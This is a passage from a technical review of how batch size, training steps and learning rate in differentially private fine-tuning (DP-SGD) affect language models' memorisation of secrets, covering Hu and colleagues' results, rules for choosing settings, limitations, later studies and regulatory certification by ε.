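| Setting doubled | GPT-2, compression ratio | Llama 2, genres revealed |
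|---|---|---|
| Batch size | +0.09 | +2.0 points |
| Steps | +0.26 | +3.3 points |
| Learning rate | +0.35 | +4.7 points |

All six effects have p-values of 2 × 10⁻⁵ or less. These are probably too small, since the 92 observations for GPT-2 match 23 combinations of settings with four seeds each, and runs with identical settings are not independent evidence about the settings. Hu and colleagues treat the regression as exploratory. The effects had the same direction in comparisons that changed one setting at a time and in a regression on the most memorised secret instead of the average.

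Guides to DP-SGD recommend large batches, many steps and fairly high learning rates because these improve accuracy at a fixed ε. Each also increases memorisation, so engineers who tune only for accuracy tend to choose a model that has memorised more.

Raising the learning rate too far can also make a model both less accurate and more prone to memorisation. In one series of GPT-2 runs, raising the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered the test loss from 2.94 to 2.87. Raising it again to 0.003 increased the loss to 3.08, yet memorisation kept rising.

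### Rules for choosing settings

Hu and colleagues turned these results into three rules for comparing two combinations with the same ε:

1. If one combination has lower values for some settings and higher values for none, prefer it.
2. If batch size × steps and the learning rate are the same, prefer the larger batch and fewer steps.
3. If batch size × steps × learning rate is the same, prefer the lower learning rate.

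For a run with 500 steps, batches of 4,096 and a learning rate of 0.001, Rule 2 favours 250 steps with batches of 8,192. Rule 3 favours 500 steps with batches of 8,192 and a learning rate of 0.0005, which needs twice as much computation.

Hu and colleagues' full procedure starts from a pool of models that are accurate enough, uses the rules to discard some, and picks the least accurate of the rest. In almost all comparisons, the chosen model had memorised less than the most accurate model in the pool. For Llama 2 7B at ε = 8, the choice was close to the best available. The pairwise rules also beat guessing, except in one case where nearly every model scored zero. Hu and colleagues derived the rules from two experiments and checked them at other budgets and on the larger GPT-2, but always with the same two sources of text.

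Hu and colleagues, as is common, do not count the pool's other models in the budget. Engineers can avoid the privacy loss from those models by training the pool on public text.

### Possible causes

One of Hu and colleagues' two hypotheses is that the final models have different true values of ε, all below the stated one. The estimates of μ in the first table show how this could happen. *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (2025) cites proofs that the privacy loss can level off, instead of growing with every step, if the attacker sees only the final model. Many of these proofs require a convex loss function, which language models don't have.

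Hu and colleagues tested the hypothesis by running Panda and colleagues' canary audit on the small GPT-2 with seven combinations of settings. The audited ε varied, but its rank correlation with the compression ratio was only −0.13. Its rank correlation with test loss was much stronger, at −0.71, so models that predicted unseen emails better tended to have higher audited values. The audit may miss most of the true privacy loss, so the hypothesis remains open.

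Their other hypothesis concerns the full privacy curve. The three runs in the first table share one (ε, δ) pair, but the longest run has the highest ε at much larger δ and the lowest at much smaller δ. Hu and colleagues don't settle which end of the curve matters for memorisation. The extraction limit 1 − f(κ) suggests that the answer depends on how easy the secret is to guess. For a genre, which is easy to guess, the large-δ end matters. Longer runs are less private there, which is consistent with the Llama 2 results. For a long email signature, the small-δ end should matter, so longer runs should memorise less, but they memorised more of those too.

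The learning rate does not change the curve, so differences in the curve cannot explain the learning rate's effect on memorisation. Neither hypothesis is strictly needed to explain that effect, since in the example with one weight, memorisation rises with the learning rate although the true privacy loss stays the same.

Hu and colleagues want an accountant that includes the learning rate, η. One exists for a related method, Langevin training, which adds noise proportional to √η instead of η, so the learning rate affects the signal-to-noise ratio. *Statistical and Privacy Guarantees for Deep M-Regression via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2026) finds that μ² then grows with the sum of the learning rates over all steps, not with the number of steps. For the same number of steps, smaller learning rates therefore give a smaller μ, but only if engineers change how they add noise.

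### How far the experiments reach

None of these results contradicts a stated ε, because ε sets only an upper limit and models can vary below it. They also provide little evidence about a secret that occurs in only one record. Each Enron secret occurs in 24 to 925 emails. An author's genre appears in 3.65 records on average in the original data, and in about 15 in the largest version, because each paraphrase is a separate record. With that many copies, group privacy gives no useful limit at ε = 8.

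The copies probably help explain the highest scores. If each genre occurred in only one record and 13.5% were the right baseline, the Gaussian curve for ε = 8 would limit a model to revealing about 74% of genres on average, and some models revealed more.

Hu and colleagues argue that the privacy unit matters less in their study because they compare models with each other. That is fair for the comparison, but the spread in memorisation between models may be a different size on data without repeated secrets.

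The baseline may also be too low, because it comes from the pretrained model, which has never seen this kind of question. A model fine-tuned on other authors would have learned which genres are common in the data, and it gets ten attempts per author, so part of the increase may come from better guessing. The choice of secrets also favours a wide spread, because Hu and colleagues kept only those that a model trained without differential privacy had memorised.

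The models were trained on shuffled batches, but their ε was computed for Poisson sampling. This mismatch was considered irrelevant because all the models have the same nominal budget, but the gap between the guarantees under the two sampling methods depends on σ and the number of steps, so models with the same stated ε may differ in their true guarantees.

The clipping norm C stayed fixed because changing it within the recommended range had little effect, but it may matter in other settings. In *Beyond Membership* (2025), planted images became harder to detect in a privately fine-tuned classifier as C increased. A likely reason is that raising C increases the noise without lengthening gradients already shorter than C.

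### Later evidence

The closest work to a replication is the benchmark by Marek and colleagues, who searched over settings at fixed budgets and also found that membership leakage varied. On GitHub code, for example, the attack's AUC was 60% with LoRA and 83% with full fine-tuning, although the models had the same perplexity. This comparison varies the training method as well as the settings, and it relies on the shadow-model attack whose results at ε = 0.1 exceed what the budget allows.

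Evidence for the learning-rate effect also comes from models trained without differential privacy, so the effect does not depend on anything specific to DP-SGD. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on student essays, invented job applications and medical cases. Higher learning rates led to more memorisation of sensitive details, and on the essays and medical cases this held even between models with the same training loss. They could not explain why, but they recommend the lowest learning rate that performs well enough.

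The learning-rate schedule also matters. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) split the training data into ten parts and presented them in a fixed order, again without differential privacy. Later parts were easier to detect when the learning rate was constant, but the last parts became much harder to detect when it fell towards zero. Records in one run can therefore face different risks under the same ε.

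In *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), the learning rate had no substantial effect on audits of models with ε = 8. This seems to conflict with the argument above, but it matches the example with one weight, where an attacker's ability to detect the record does not depend on the learning rate either. In *Beyond Membership*, however, the learning rate and the number of steps did affect audit results for canaries that resembled training data.

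Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, examined how the number of updates affects memorisation. They fine-tuned four models on security-scan records containing 20 canaries, each repeated ten times. Ordinary training used about 2,400 updates. Training with larger batches used about 300 and led to much less memorisation, even without clipping or noise. Adding DP-SGD at ε = 8 or ε = 2 made no further significant difference to memorisation.

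They attribute the reduction to the smaller number of updates, because stopping ordinary training after 300 updates produced almost exactly the same reduction on average. But that control kept the small batches, so it also cut the number of times the model saw each canary from 30 to about four, and it cannot separate the effect of fewer updates from that of fewer exposures. The experiment does show that comparing DP-SGD with an ordinary run that makes eight times as many updates can overstate how much the noise reduces memorisation.

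The same caution applies to the finding by Noor and colleagues that DP-SGD models leaked no secrets even after 50 repetitions. Their main experiment used one batch size and a learning rate of 0.00001, a fiftieth of the lowest rate in Hu and colleagues' Llama 2 runs. The rates are not directly comparable because the models and data differ, but the result may not hold for more aggressive settings.

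### Certifying models by ε

Suppose a regulator finds in a test that a model with ε = 8 reveals few secrets, and approves every model with ε of 8 or less. Another developer then trains a model with ε = 4, a higher learning rate and more steps, and it reveals more. The regulator's standard wrongly treats one model's test result as a property of ε, and Hu and colleagues warn against standards of this kind.

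A standard based on the proven limit, 1 − f(κ), avoids the problem because that limit holds for every learning rate. Similar limits can be derived for scores like the compression ratio, although Hu and colleagues say they are generally unavailable. Anyone with the model can check whether a secret's ratio exceeds 1, so the privacy guarantee also limits the probability that it does. If the ratio would exceed 1 in 1% of runs without the record, a 0.5-GDP guarantee allows this in at most 3.4% of runs with it. It is hard to estimate the 1% and to know how many records contain the secret.

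When the limit is tight, the settings can make little difference. For a random six-digit number in one of the hospital's letters, the 0.001% limit for a single run holds at every learning rate. For a phone number that appears in fifty letters, the guarantee at ε = 8 gives no useful limit, and whether the model reveals the number may depend on the settings. In such cases a regulator would have to test the model the developer intends to release.

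Developers can also train models to do well on such tests. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter to DP-SGD that removes unusual records during training. The filter scores each record using only that record and the privately trained model, so neighbouring datasets remain neighbours after filtering and the proven ε does not change. Audits of the filtered models gave an ε near zero, with little loss of accuracy. Modi and colleagues acknowledge that either these models really are more private or existing audits miss something.
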